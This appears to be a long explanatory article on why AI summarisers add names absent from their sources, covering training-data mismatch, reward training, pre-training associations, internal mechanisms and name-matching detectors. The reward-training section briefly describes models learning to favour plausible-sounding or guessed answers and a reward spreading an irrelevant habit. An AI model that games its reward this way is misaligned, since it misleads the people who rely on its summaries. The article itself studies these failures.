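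The amount of rewording a task requires probably affects added names more than other errors, since purely extractive systems cannot add names. PtGen, which could copy single words from the article, had extrinsic content in fewer summaries than TConvS2S, but it also had the highest share of summaries with intrinsic errors. Copying seems to have excluded some outside material without ensuring that PtGen combined the copied words correctly.

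XSum is an extreme case because its summaries are one-sentence introductions. Today's models usually have an easier task. Vectara lets them use up to a fifth of the article's length and tells them to rely only on the passage. Liu and colleagues found that current models also follow the order of the source more closely than human writers do and condense it less. The difference between a rate above 70% in 2020 and one near 10% in 2025 therefore comes only partly from better models. The task was also easier, and the summaries were checked differently.

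## How do training summaries teach a model to add names?

XSum's human summaries contain a high share of unsupported content because of how researchers built the collection. They used each article's opening sentence as the reference summary and kept only the rest of the article as the source. If a town's name appears in the opening sentence but the rest of the article refers to it only as "the town", the name is in the summary but not in the source.

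A model fine-tuned on such pairs therefore learns from summaries containing names it had no way of finding.

### Why guessing a name pays off in training

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to give the reference summaries a higher probability. It does this by minimising a number known as the loss:

L = −ln P(w₁ | s) − ln P(w₂ | s, w₁) − … − ln P(wₙ | s, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here s is the source and w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the reference summary. A token adds almost nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability near 1, and a lot if the probability was low.

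Suppose an article opens with "Leeds City Council has delayed a bus-lane scheme" and from then on refers only to "the council". An XSum-style pair removes that opening sentence from the source and uses it as the reference summary, so "Leeds" appears only in the summary. The model might give "Leeds" a probability of 0.01, which adds 4.6 to the loss. At 0.3, the word would add only 1.2. Training therefore changes the weights to make "Leeds" more likely for sources of this kind. The model can't copy the name from the source, so it can reduce this part of the loss only by guessing better.

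Suppose 100 training pairs have sources that mention an unnamed council. The reference summary starts with "Leeds" in 30 of them, "Bristol" in 25, "Hull" in 25 and "A", as in "A council", in 20. If the model can't tell the sources apart, it gets the lowest average loss on the first word, 1.38, by matching these proportions. A model that gave "A" a probability of 0.97 and each city 0.01 would have an average loss of 3.69, so training pushes the model away from almost always writing "A". Given a new article about an unnamed council, the fine-tuned model has an 80% chance of naming one of the three cities. If the software always picks the most likely word, the model writes "Leeds" every time and is right for about 30% of such articles.

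Nothing in the formula checks whether a name is in the source. The model learns to copy names where it can and to supply one where a summary would usually have one. (Which name it supplies depends partly on associations from pre-training.)

A model can also add names when it summarizes articles that have no such gap. In the coffee example from Nan and colleagues, the journalist's sentence about a gene that appears to curb coffee consumption named no country. The model still added the UK, perhaps because so many BBC summaries mention a place.

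### Removing the mismatched pairs

Nan and colleagues suspected that the training data caused most of the added names. They first measured precision-source for the human summaries in three news collections, then deleted every summary sentence containing a name that the source lacked and retrained BART. XSum summaries have only one sentence, so deleting that sentence removed the whole article-summary pair from the training data.

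| Collection | Precision-source of human summaries | Training pairs before → after filtering | Precision-source of the model's summaries before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 79.0% | 203,540 → 135,155 | 93.6% → 98.2% |
| Newsroom | 90.6% | 922,500 → 855,975 | 97.0% → 98.0% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 96.5% | 287,112 → 286,791 | 99.4% → 99.9% |

The model added the most names on the collection whose human summaries had the most names with no match in the source, and filtering also helped most there. On XSum, filtering cut the share of unmatched names from 6.4% to 1.8%. The retrained model still reproduced about 80% of the names in the reference summaries, so the drop did not come just from avoiding names. For the coffee article, it wrote that the desire to drink coffee may be in our DNA, and mentioned no country.

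The result is weaker because Nan and colleagues tested both models only on the 7,574 of XSum's 11,299 test articles whose human summaries had passed the same filter. They did this so that an added name wouldn't count as correct just because the journalist had used it too. That matters for scores that compare a model's summary with the human one, but precision-source only checks the summary against the article, so they could have used every article. The excluded third probably includes many articles that never name their town or main character, which are the ones most likely to make a model guess. It is not known how much filtering helps with those articles.

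Another weakness is the loose matching rule, which would accept "Leeds United" in a summary of the invented Leeds post. The same rule selected the training pairs and scored the results, so a mismatch it missed could stay in the training data and go unnoticed in the output. Nan and colleagues checked the rule by hand on ten human-written summaries and found no errors. But their figure of 6.4% before filtering is far below the roughly 30% of items that Cao and colleagues found unsupported when they checked BART's XSum summaries by hand. Although the two studies used different articles and counted different things, the gap is so large that 98% is hardly a realistic estimate of how well the filtered model would do in ordinary use.

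*On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) later tested the same idea and reports that removing unsupported names from the training summaries cut the hallucination rate by 26.8% on the CNN collection, but by only 3.3% on XSum. Cleaning the data helped in both studies, but the results differ on how much it helps on XSum, where the mismatch is worst.

### Tracing a wrong name to its training examples

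Filtering treats the mismatched pairs as a group. In *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) instead started from wrong names in a model's summaries and searched for the training pairs that caused them.

Researchers planted errors in XSum so that they would know the right answer in advance. Where an article and its summary both mentioned England, they changed England to China in the summary about half the time. One altered summary had China reaching the quarter-finals of the Women's World Cup with a goal by Lucy Bronze, an England player. They also changed Wales to Scotland, Australia to France and London to Belfast. The number of altered pairs ranged from 722 for Australia to 2,383 for England, or between 0.35% and 1.2% of the training data. A small BART model trained on this data made the same swaps in summaries of new articles.

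This is direct evidence that training summaries can teach a model to use a particular wrong name, even when the right one is in the source. About half of the relevant summaries contained the swap, so the result doesn't show that a few errors would be enough.

To find the altered pairs, Ladhak and colleagues wrote corrected versions of five summaries that had the wrong name. They briefly trained one copy of the model on the wrong versions and another on the corrected ones, then calculated the loss of every original training pair under both copies. If learning the correction makes a training pair harder to predict, that pair probably encouraged the error. They trained a classifier on the 500 most and 500 least suspicious pairs and used it to rank the whole training set.

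Their method scored 93% on mean average precision, where 100% means that every planted error ranks above every other training pair. The best alternative, a search for training pairs with similar wording, scored 13%, and a random order scored less than 1%.

They also tried the method on errors they had not planted. A larger BART model trained on New York Times articles wrote summaries in which 18.05% included a person's name with no match in the article. They used 20 of these summaries to rank the training pairs, removed the most suspicious pairs and retrained the model.

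| Training pairs removed | Summaries with an unsupported person's name |
|---|---|
| None | 18.05% |
| 50,000 chosen by TracIn, an older tracing method | 17.86% |
| 20,000 chosen by the new method | 11.90% |
| 23,000 in which a name recogniser found an unsupported person | 7.14% |
| 50,000 chosen by the new method | 5.24% |

In the TracIn row, removing 50,000 wrongly chosen pairs made almost no difference, so the improvement in the other rows did not come simply from having less data. Nan's experiment could not rule out that explanation because it had no comparison with a model trained on a smaller but unfiltered set.

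The 7.14% remained after the researchers had removed every pair that the recogniser flagged. Some of it may come from mismatches that the recogniser missed, and Ladhak and colleagues did find such cases. The rest could have another cause, such as a misleading pattern that the model picked up from clean training pairs. Ladhak and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the errors come from bad pairs and might not help in that case.

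In speech recognition, the wording of added text sometimes suggests where it came from. OpenAI's Whisper, which turns speech into text, should write nothing when nobody speaks. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran it on 301,317 recordings without speech, and it produced text for 40.3% of them. Common outputs included "thanks for watching", "subtitles by the amara org community" and "transcript emily beynon". In Arabic, Talafha, Abu Alhassan and Abdul-Mageed (2025), in *Context-Aware Whisper for Arabic ASR Under Linguistic Varieties*, found a credit to a translator, Nancy Kangar, and *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) records a subtitle credit at the end of a real conversation. Whisper probably learned these lines from subtitle files, which contain credits that nobody speaks, a mismatch like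 XSum's. The studies infer this from the wording and did not find the lines in Whisper's training data. According to *Swedish Whispers* (2025), another possible cause is a lack of silent training recordings with empty transcripts. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, retrained Whisper with such recordings and with synthetic speech in which a voice says the phrases. In a test of only 42 silent clips, the share that produced words fell from 61.9% to 2.4%, but the retrained model still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without voices.

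### Does this explain the errors of current models?

Current assistants learn to summarise from a much broader mix of instructions and responses than XSum. Their makers mostly keep this data private, so outsiders can't count the mismatched pairs. The best available evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers have fine-tuned newer models on summaries that doctors wrote for patients.

*A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared 100 of these summaries with the section of the medical notes used as their source. Two senior medical students marked 286 errors, 18 of them unsupported names. In most cases the doctor was probably right and had the information from elsewhere, such as another part of the patient's record, so the summary is good for the patient but a poor training example.

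Hegselmann and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 100 summaries, and it made an average of 2.60 errors per summary. When they first removed the unsupported facts from those summaries, the average fell to 1.55. They gave GPT-4 five examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it. Removing the unsupported facts from those examples lowered its average from 0.70 to 0.40, a difference they called marginal. With no examples, GPT-4 averaged 0.45 errors.

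Llama 2 70B was a base model, without training to follow instructions. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already had that training, on clinicians' summaries. Hallucinations in its test summaries rose from 29 with a prompt alone to 57 after fine-tuning, although human judges found the text more fluent. Unsupported names rose only from one to three, too few to support a conclusion about names. The results show that mismatched summaries can make an instruction-trained model less faithful, which matters to any organisation that fine-tunes a model on its own archive. Mismatched summaries can't be the whole explanation for hallucinations, since GPT-5 produced 36 on the same task without such fine-tuning.

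General instruction training may also teach a model to give less weight to text supplied by the user. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) examined three instruction collections and found few examples whose answer depended on such text. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes earlier research in which fine-tuning on answers that a model already knew made it rely more on memory. Unlike in XSum, where the source lacks a name that the summary needs, the model can often answer the examples in these collections without using any source.

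Developers could correct the balance by training on more tasks that depend on a source, but this can make a model worse at following instructions. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) trained Vicuna-7B, an early open model, on such tasks. The model became more faithful to its sources, but its scores for following instructions fell by 37.9%.

Human-written answers are not always the best training material either. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that models wrote more accurately after training on model-written text that the model judged to be true than after training on text known to be factual. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025) found that training on model-written answers to product questions led to fewer hallucinations than training on crowd workers' answers. Neither study tested summaries, but both results fit the XSum explanation. People's answers can draw on knowledge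 that a model lacks, so a model trained to reproduce them may learn to state things it has no basis for.

### Training by reward

In reward training, which comes after fine-tuning, the model writes several responses, a scoring program rates each one, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer is often a reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer. Unlike fine-tuning, reward training has no reference summary for the model to reproduce, so added names become more likely only if responses containing them score higher. A scorer that compares each summary with its source should discourage added names, but one that rates how informative a summary sounds might encourage them.

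*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reviews two reasons for concern. Reward models can misjudge whether an answer is true, so training against them can favour answers that merely sound plausible. Many tests also give more credit for a guess than for admitting uncertainty. But no published experiment seems to have tested whether people or reward models prefer a summary with an unsupported name to the same summary without it.

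The closest evidence is mixed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and model judges chose the wordier of two answers 60.1% of the time, and traced such biases to the models' training data. Longer summaries have more room for added names. However, the same study also found a bias towards vague answers, which would favour "a local politician" over "Joan Pell".

Reasoning models, which reason at length before answering, are trained largely with rewards, and some studies find them less faithful to a text. In *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025), they tended to add details absent from the reference material. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that small reasoning models often reached a correct answer through steps that the supplied text did not support. A reward for the final answer alone would not discourage such steps.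 Neither study shows that reward training is the cause, because reasoning models differ from other models in several ways.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of putting goblins and gremlins into metaphors to a reward used in training. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for the assistant, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions. OpenAI compared training responses to the same tasks with and without the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to favour the responses with creatures.

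The word also spread to responses outside that personality, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI thinks that reusing the models' own responses as fine-tuning examples reinforced the habit, and it found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model was already in training by the time OpenAI identified the cause and removed the reward, so OpenAI had to instruct its coding assistant, Codex, not to mention the creatures.

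"Goblin" is an ordinary word, and these responses weren't summaries, so the case shows that a reward can spread an irrelevant word, but not that rewards cause added names. It was also unusually easy to investigate, because the same few words kept appearing and OpenAI could search for them. If a model adds Leeds United to one summary and Joan Pell to the next, there is no repeated word to search for.

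## How do associations from pre-training decide which name appears?

Mismatched training pairs only partly explain which name a model supplies. Much of the choice depends on associations, the links between words that the model learned in pre-training. For example, "Leeds" is associated with "United", and "tennis" with the names of famous players. When the source gives only weak evidence for the next word, these associations can determine which word the model produces.

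### How "United" can beat "City"

Consider the invented Leeds post at the point where the model has written "Leeds" and needs another word. Suppose the post alone, without any habits from pre-training, would give "City" a probability of 0.97 and "United" 0.01. Suppose also that pre-training alone, without the post, would give "United" 0.60 and "City" 0.10, because the training text contains far more about the football club than about the council. A weighted average is a simple way to combine the two:

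P(word) = λ × P(word, from the post) + (1 − λ) × P(word, from pre-training)

Here λ is the weight of the source, between 0 and 1.

| Weight of the source (λ) | Probability of "City" | Probability of "United" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.48 |

With a weight of 0.95, "United" appears only if random sampling happens to pick an unlikely word. It becomes the most likely word when the weight falls below about 0.34, so at 0.20 a model that always picks the most likely word would write "Leeds United" every time. The association with "United" is equally strong in all three rows, and only the influence of the post changes.

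The average is a simplification because real networks have no single setting like λ. They calculate each probability from all the words at once, and the source's influence can vary from one word to the next.

It also cannot explain "Arsenal", which is the first word of the summary it appears in. If the post and the model's habits both give "Arsenal" almost no probability, no value of λ makes it likely. An explanation would need indirect associations, for example from "Leeds" to football and from football to other clubs.

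### Nationalities guessed from people's names

The most direct evidence that associations affect summaries comes from *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* by Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023). They collected the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of more than nine thousand people, each of which stated the person's nationality. They then replaced each person's name with that of someone from another country and left the rest of the text unchanged. A faithful summary would keep the nationality stated in the text.

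One biography described Antoine Richard, a former sprinter from France. The researchers replaced his name with Naoki Tsukahara, but the text still described him as a French champion. BART, fine-tuned on XSum, generated the claim that Tsukahara "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother". Tokyo and Japan are added names, since the altered biography mentioned neither.

For each pair of countries, the researchers sampled 400 altered biographies and counted the summaries that gave the nationality suggested by the new name. They tested BART and another summariser, PEGASUS. To measure the association, they had the pre-trained versions of both models fill in the missing country in a sentence about a named person's citizenship. The table compares how often the models guessed the name's country of origin with how often summaries wrongly gave that nationality.

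| Origin of the new name | BART: country guessed from name | BART: wrong nationality in summary | PEGASUS: country guessed from name | PEGASUS: wrong nationality in summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 14.3% | 2.8% | 12.3% | 0.6% |
| Europe | 54.5% | 13.1% | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Asia | 71.2% | 27.1% | 44.0% | 4.6% |
| Africa | 35.3% | 3.7% | 15.7% | 1.6% |

Countries with stronger associations had more errors. The rank correlation was about 0.8 for both models, where 1 would mean that the two measures put the countries in the same order. PEGASUS made fewer errors overall, probably because it copied more from the source. Its copied passages averaged 8.5 tokens, compared with 2 for BART.

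The models might have memorised the biographies, since their pre-training data probably included Wikipedia. To check, the researchers inserted European and Asian names from another source. The pattern remained, with error rates of 2% for France and 4% for Germany but 26% for China and 32% for Vietnam.

Changing the fine-tuning affected how often BART made these errors but had little effect on which nationalities it added. Fine-tuning it on CNN/DailyMail or New York Times articles instead of XSum made the errors much rarer, yet their correlation with the associations was even higher, at 0.91 and 0.94. Training only a small set of added weights cut the overall error rate from 12.9% to 6.7% and left the pattern across countries unchanged. Pre-training therefore seems to influence which nationality a model adds.

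This is only a correlation across fifteen countries, because the researchers did not change the pre-training text. They also could not establish why the associations were strongest for Asian names. The reason may be that Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese names are each associated with a single country, whereas Swahili names are common to several.

BART and PEGASUS are old models, and later work, such as *AdvSumm* (2025), has used the same test mainly to develop remedies. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) included both general-purpose chat models and dedicated summarisers. Where it found gender bias in their summaries, the bias was often linked to hallucinations.

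### Ambiguous texts and Apple's model

More recently, the non-profit AI Forensics tested the on-device model behind Apple's notification summaries on 900 short texts that left some social detail unspecified. In one example from The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the text mentioned two clients, one of them gay, and did not specify which had tested positive. The summary attributed the positive result to the gay client.

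Apple's model invented an association of this kind 15% of the time, and 72% of those associations followed a stereotype. Google's Gemma3-1B, which has about a third as many parameters, invented one only 6% of the time, and 59% of those were stereotyped. Apple's model therefore invented a stereotyped association in about 11% of cases, compared with about 3.5% for Google's. If a random choice between two people would match the stereotype half the time, 59% is only slightly above chance, while 72% is a clearer sign of learned associations. Because the smaller model invented associations less often, small size alone does not explain Apple's result.

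AI Forensics ran a larger test with more than 70,000 texts. Each text mentioned two people with different jobs and used a pronoun that could refer to either. Apple's model linked the pronoun to one of them in 77% of cases, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. It tended to link "she" to a nurse and "he" to a surgeon.

In most of these errors, the model misplaced an attribute rather than adding a name. Both clients and the positive test were in the source, and the model connected them without evidence. The results show that associations affect which of the people already mentioned the model chooses, but they are weaker evidence that associations lead it to add someone new. The researchers also made the texts ambiguous on purpose, as AppleInsider pointed out, so 15% is not an error rate for ordinary notifications.

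### Associations that work at a distance

A word can influence a name without being next to it. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, call one form of this semantic leakage. Given the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o wrote "school bus driver". The colour influenced the answer even though liking yellow has nothing to do with a person's job.

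Some completions included names that the prompts didn't mention. GPT-3.5 completed a sentence about a firefighter's favourite song with "Ring of Fire" by Johnny Cash, and one about a postman's with "Signed, Sealed, Delivered" by Stevie Wonder. In each case, the meaning of the job led to a song title, and the title led to the singer. A link from "Leeds" to Arsenal through football would be similar.

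Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 such prompts and paired each with a control version that left out the irrelevant detail. They ran 13 models at four temperatures and, where possible, repeated each prompt ten times. They then used software to measure whether the completion from the full prompt or the one from the control was closer in meaning to the detail. A model without leakage would score 50%. The models scored between 61% and 86%, depending on the model and the similarity measure.

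Llama models leaked most when the software always picked the most likely token, so randomness does not explain the leakage. Llama models with instruction training also leaked more than the versions without it, though the difference was not statistically significant for one of the five pairs. Semantic leakage is therefore relevant to today's assistants, which have all had this training.

However, the experiment did not test summaries, where the prompt supplies the facts. A prompt about a favourite song forces the model to invent a song. The scores also measure bias towards the irrelevant detail, so a score of 85% does not mean that 85% of completions were wrong.

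Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, express associations at a distance as a formula. For a name n in the output and a group of words s in the input, which need not be next to each other, the strength of the association is

Ψ(n, s) = log [P(n in the output, given s in the input) / P(n in the output)].

It is positive if the words make the name more likely and negative if they make it less likely. If the associations act independently, the log-probability of a name is a starting value plus the sum of all the associations in the input x:

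log P(n | x) = log P(n) + Ψ(n, s₁) + Ψ(n, s₂) + …

In one example, a text described a successful singer born in New York and ended "He is El". A correct answer was Elvis Crespo. Adding that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made "Elton John" more likely, because John wrote songs for the film and the word "never" did not cancel the association.

To apply the formula to Arsenal with invented numbers, suppose the name begins one summary in 10,000. If "Leeds" in the source makes it five times as likely and "Tuesday", a common day for midweek matches, doubles that, the probability rises to one in 1,000. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so several weak associations can combine into a strong one. But the post mentions "Leeds City Council", which would normally make "Leeds" a far more likely first word. A regular Arsenal error would need another cause, such as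 football news elsewhere in the input or a pattern learned in fine-tuning.

To test their theory, Sun, Gai and colleagues used seven sets of questions from HALoGEN and searched each input for the words that most reliably reproduced a particular wrong output when the rest of the input was changed. When they kept half of the input's tokens, the words they found reproduced the error 46.5% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 19.8% for the best standard method that finished in time.

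For one model, Olmo-7B, the training data is public, so they could also count how often the triggering words appeared together with the wrong output in the training documents. The more often the two appeared together, the more reliably the triggering words reproduced the error, with a correlation of 0.72. This is unusually direct evidence that wrong outputs can come from words that often occur together in the training text.

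HALoGEN includes a summarisation task, but Sun, Gai and colleagues left it out and used only tasks that a program could check. One of their examples resembles summarisation, but the model had no source text. They asked GPT-4o to summarise a research paper and gave it only a link, which it could not open. It guessed wrongly from memory, describing "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", a famous paper from the same period. It still named that paper when random words replaced most of the request.

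### When a common pattern hides a detail

The word "Council" should be enough to rule out a football club, but models sometimes ignore a detail plainly in the input. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) named one form of this problem "knowledge overshadowing", in which a common condition in a request suppresses a rarer one.

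In a second paper, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, many of the same researchers (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked a Qwen model to name a very famous African researcher in machine learning, and it answered Yoshua Bengio. They attribute the answer to "machine learning" overshadowing "African".

They measured the effect by training models from scratch on artificial sequences, which let them control how often each pattern appeared. Suppose one pattern is common and a similar one is rare. The hallucination rate (HR) is how often the model gives the common pattern's answer to the rare prompt, where it is wrong. The recall rate (RR) is how often it gives the same answer to the common prompt, where it is right. Their ratio is the relative hallucination rate, R = HR / RR.

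The ratio rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each of three quantities:

R(P) = α log(P / P꜀)

R(L) = β log(L / L꜀)

R(S) = γ log(S / S꜀)

P is how many times more often the common pattern appears in the training data. L is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that makes it different. S is the size of the model. The researchers varied one quantity at a time and fitted the other symbols, which are constants, to their results.

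If the training text mentioned Leeds United ten times for every mention of Leeds City Council, P would be 10. Because of the logarithm, raising P from 10 to 100 would increase R as much as raising it from 1 to 10. The second formula concerns the balance within a prompt. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing word, "singer", is one of seven words, so L is 7. One model answered that prompt with Kim Jong Un, the country's leader.

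The effect of length also appeared in GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues changed Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which a cat in a box may be alive or dead, so that the cat was already dead when it was put in the box. GPT-4o correctly gave the cat no chance of being alive. When they described the box at greater length, the model answered 50%, although both versions included the word "dead". A single mention of a council in a long post full of sports vocabulary might lose its influence in the same way.

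Lines fitted to the artificial data also predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary language, with an average relative error of 8.0%. Those models were tested on questions about places, logic and proverbs rather than on summarization, so the constants can't predict how often a summary will mention Leeds United.

The third formula and the evidence that larger models write more faithful summaries could both be true, although they seem to conflict. A larger model may have stronger habits and still be better at using a source, and the artificial test was designed to measure the habits.

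### How newly learned words spread

Associations can also come from text a model learned recently. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. Each text contained one of 12 keywords, all colours, foods, jobs or places. One strange text about hurricanes linked joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model wrote that polluted water was often muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion".

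The researchers call this priming. They measured it by dividing the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, then averaging this ratio over unrelated sentences on the same theme. The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword had been in the original text. Priming tended to occur when the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in 1,000, and there was very little above that level. Three presentations of a text were enough for this relationship to appear, and it held in models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families.

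Surprise seems to be a cause of the spread. When the researchers rewrote the texts to make the keyword less surprising, priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two families. They could not explain the mechanism.

Three of the keywords were country names (Guatemala, Tajikistan and Canada), so the effect is not limited to ordinary words. The effect was much weaker when the test sentence had a different theme. A summariser fine-tuned on surprising articles about Arsenal might therefore mention the club more often when summarising other football stories, but this would be less likely with a council report. This is speculation, because the experiment tested sentence completions, not summaries.

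The researchers also put the strange text in the prompt instead of training on it, and the relationship between surprise and priming was much weaker. A name in another document in the same prompt may still appear in a summary, but these results are not good evidence for how that happens.

### What happens inside the model

Experiments on a network's inputs and outputs show that associations matter, but not how the network uses them. To learn how, interpretability researchers study the numbers it calculates in between. They often look for a "direction", a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to a property such as whether a name is familiar.

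*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found directions in a model's activations that indicate whether it can recall facts about a name, such as an athlete's or a film's. Changing the activations along these directions made a model refuse questions about familiar people or invent details about unfamiliar ones, so the directions partly control the answer. A model that treats an unfamiliar name as familiar may then invent details.

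*Contrastive Projection* (2026) examined what a name contributes inside Phi-2, a small language model. The name Tesla added associations with alternating current, and Curie added associations with radioactivity. An invented name added only fragments of the name itself. This suggests that an unknown councillor's name would give a model little to draw on, and the surrounding words would have more influence over any details it added. However, the test used incomplete sentences about inventors and similar figures, not summaries.

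Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested whether 31 models would answer from a supplied text or from memory. They gave each model a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. Across the models, about 30% of answers to questions about capitals came from memory. Larger models relied more on memory, with a rank correlation of 0.48 between size and memorised answers. In 17 of the models, memorised answers were also more frequent for countries whose names are common in ordinary text, but Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, did not show this pattern.

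Small changes to the prompt had large effects. In Qwen3-14B, starting the sentence with "Of course" instead of asking a question changed the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. Adding a fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting the false statement made every model more likely to follow the text. Later training had no consistent effect. It reduced reliance on memory by an average of 12.7 points in the Qwen3 models but increased it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

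In terms of the Leeds example, λ can vary between prompts for the same model. The model can follow the source in one prompt and its memory in another. Fouilhé and colleagues also tracked the competition between the two answers through the network's layers and found that they separated clearly only in the second half.

The way a text presents a claim also affects whether a model follows it. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, told models either that grass is definitely purple or that, according to an unverified rumour, it is purple. The models followed the confident version much more often. The researchers then took matching prompts and swapped the internal values that represented this difference in authority. The swap reproduced 68% of the difference in behaviour in a Qwen model, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in OLMo.

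The directions did not transfer well to other tasks. Those learned from questions about colours accounted for about 9% of the difference on questions about materials, compared with 57% for directions learned from the materials questions. So there may be no single internal mechanism that makes a model stick to its source.

Both studies of memory and context tested short answers to simple questions, and in both the text was false and the model's memory was true. Summarising usually reverses this, because the summary should match the source and the association causes the error. Memory and context probably compete in a similar way in summaries, but nobody in these experiments traced an added name in a summary through the network.

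### Does this explain the Nadal alert?

The Nadal notification looks like overshadowing. The model wrote "Brazilian tennis player" first, so a name was a natural next step. Apple trains its models on licensed text and public web pages, which almost certainly mention Rafael Nadal far more often than João Lucas Reis da Silva. If "tennis player" had more influence than "Brazilian", Nadal would be a likely choice, just as Bengio was for the Qwen model.

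This explanation fits better if the unpublished alert didn't include the name Reis da Silva, because the model then had no name to copy and could rely only on associations. If the alert did include it, an association had to override it, which would require the source to have had very little influence. An alert is also much shorter than the supporting passages that made models follow the text in the experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues, so it may have had less influence than a full article would.

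*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes models' errors in choosing between two scientists to specific associations, such as those between a person and an award or institution. It tested GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models on 2,925 questions. Fame alone does not explain the errors well, because the models made fewer of them when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. In one Claude setting, the error rate was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% in the others. For Nadal, the association would have to be with tennis or something else in the alert.

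The word "Brazilian" is also a problem for this account, because an association with the whole phrase "Brazilian tennis player" should favour someone like Gustavo Kuerten, a former world number one from Brazil. The account works only if "Brazilian" had little influence on the choice of name, even though the model had just written it. Other explanations are possible, including a mention of Nadal in another alert or a habit learned in fine-tuning.

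Apple could test whether a learned association produced Nadal's name by running the same version of the model on the original alert many times, changing one word at a time. If replacing "tennis" with "football" produced a famous footballer, an association would be the likely cause. If Nadal's name still appeared, it would have to have another cause. Outsiders can't run this test without the alert, so the role of associations in this case remains a hypothesis.

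## Can a program find the added name by looking for it in the source?

A program doesn't need to know why a model wrote "Arsenal" to notice that the word is not in the post. The simplest detector compares the names in a summary with the text of the source:

1. Run a named-entity recogniser on the summary to extract its names.
2. Normalise each name, for example by putting it in lower case and removing a possessive "'s", and do the same to the source.
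3. Search the source for each name.
4. Flag every name that the search does not find.

The share of names that pass the search is precision-source.

The recogniser should return two names for the invented summary "Arsenal delays bus-lane scheme after Amina Shah objects". The search finds "amina shah" in the post but not "arsenal", so the program flags Arsenal. If the summary begins with "Leeds United" instead, the result depends on whether a partial match counts, because the post contains "leeds" but not "leeds united".

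### How much of the name has to match

Nan and colleagues accept a name if any word in it, other than stop words such as "the", appears in the source. This lets a summary use "Barack Obama" where the article has only "Obama". But the rule also accepts "Leeds United", because the post contains "Leeds", and it accepts "Nigel Goldsmith" and "Zac Goldwin", from the summaries about the London mayoral candidate, because each shares a word with "Zac Goldsmith".

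Searching for the whole name catches all three, but it also flags names that differ from the source only in form.

| Source | Summary | Any word matches | Whole name matches | Is the name added? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds City Council | Leeds United | accepts | flags | yes |
| (no such name) | Arsenal | flags | flags | yes |
| Zac Goldsmith | Nigel Goldsmith | accepts | flags | yes |
| Zac Goldsmith | Zac Goldwin | accepts | flags | yes |
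| Amina Shah | Shah | accepts | accepts | no |
| Leeds City Council | Leeds Council | accepts | flags | no |
| Britain | British | flags | flags | no |
| Artificial Intelligence | AI | flags | flags | no |

The last row comes from *Hallucination or Creativity?* (Argese, Lisena and Troncy, 2026), which compared ways of finding hallucinations in stories that models had written from scientific papers. Its crudest detector treated every capitalised word as a name. It flagged plurals, possessives, and "AI" when the source paper had only the full phrase. Small programming choices also matter, since a search for letters instead of whole words would find "AI" inside "said" in the Leeds post.

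A program that requires exact matches will raise many false alarms, because harmless variants of names are common. In *Extracting Summary Knowledge Graphs from Long Documents* (2020), 30% of the terms that annotators had marked had no exact match in the text of the research paper. A looser rule, which compared shared strings of letters, raised the proportion of terms matched from 60% to 80%, but about a tenth of the matches in a hand-checked sample joined two different things.

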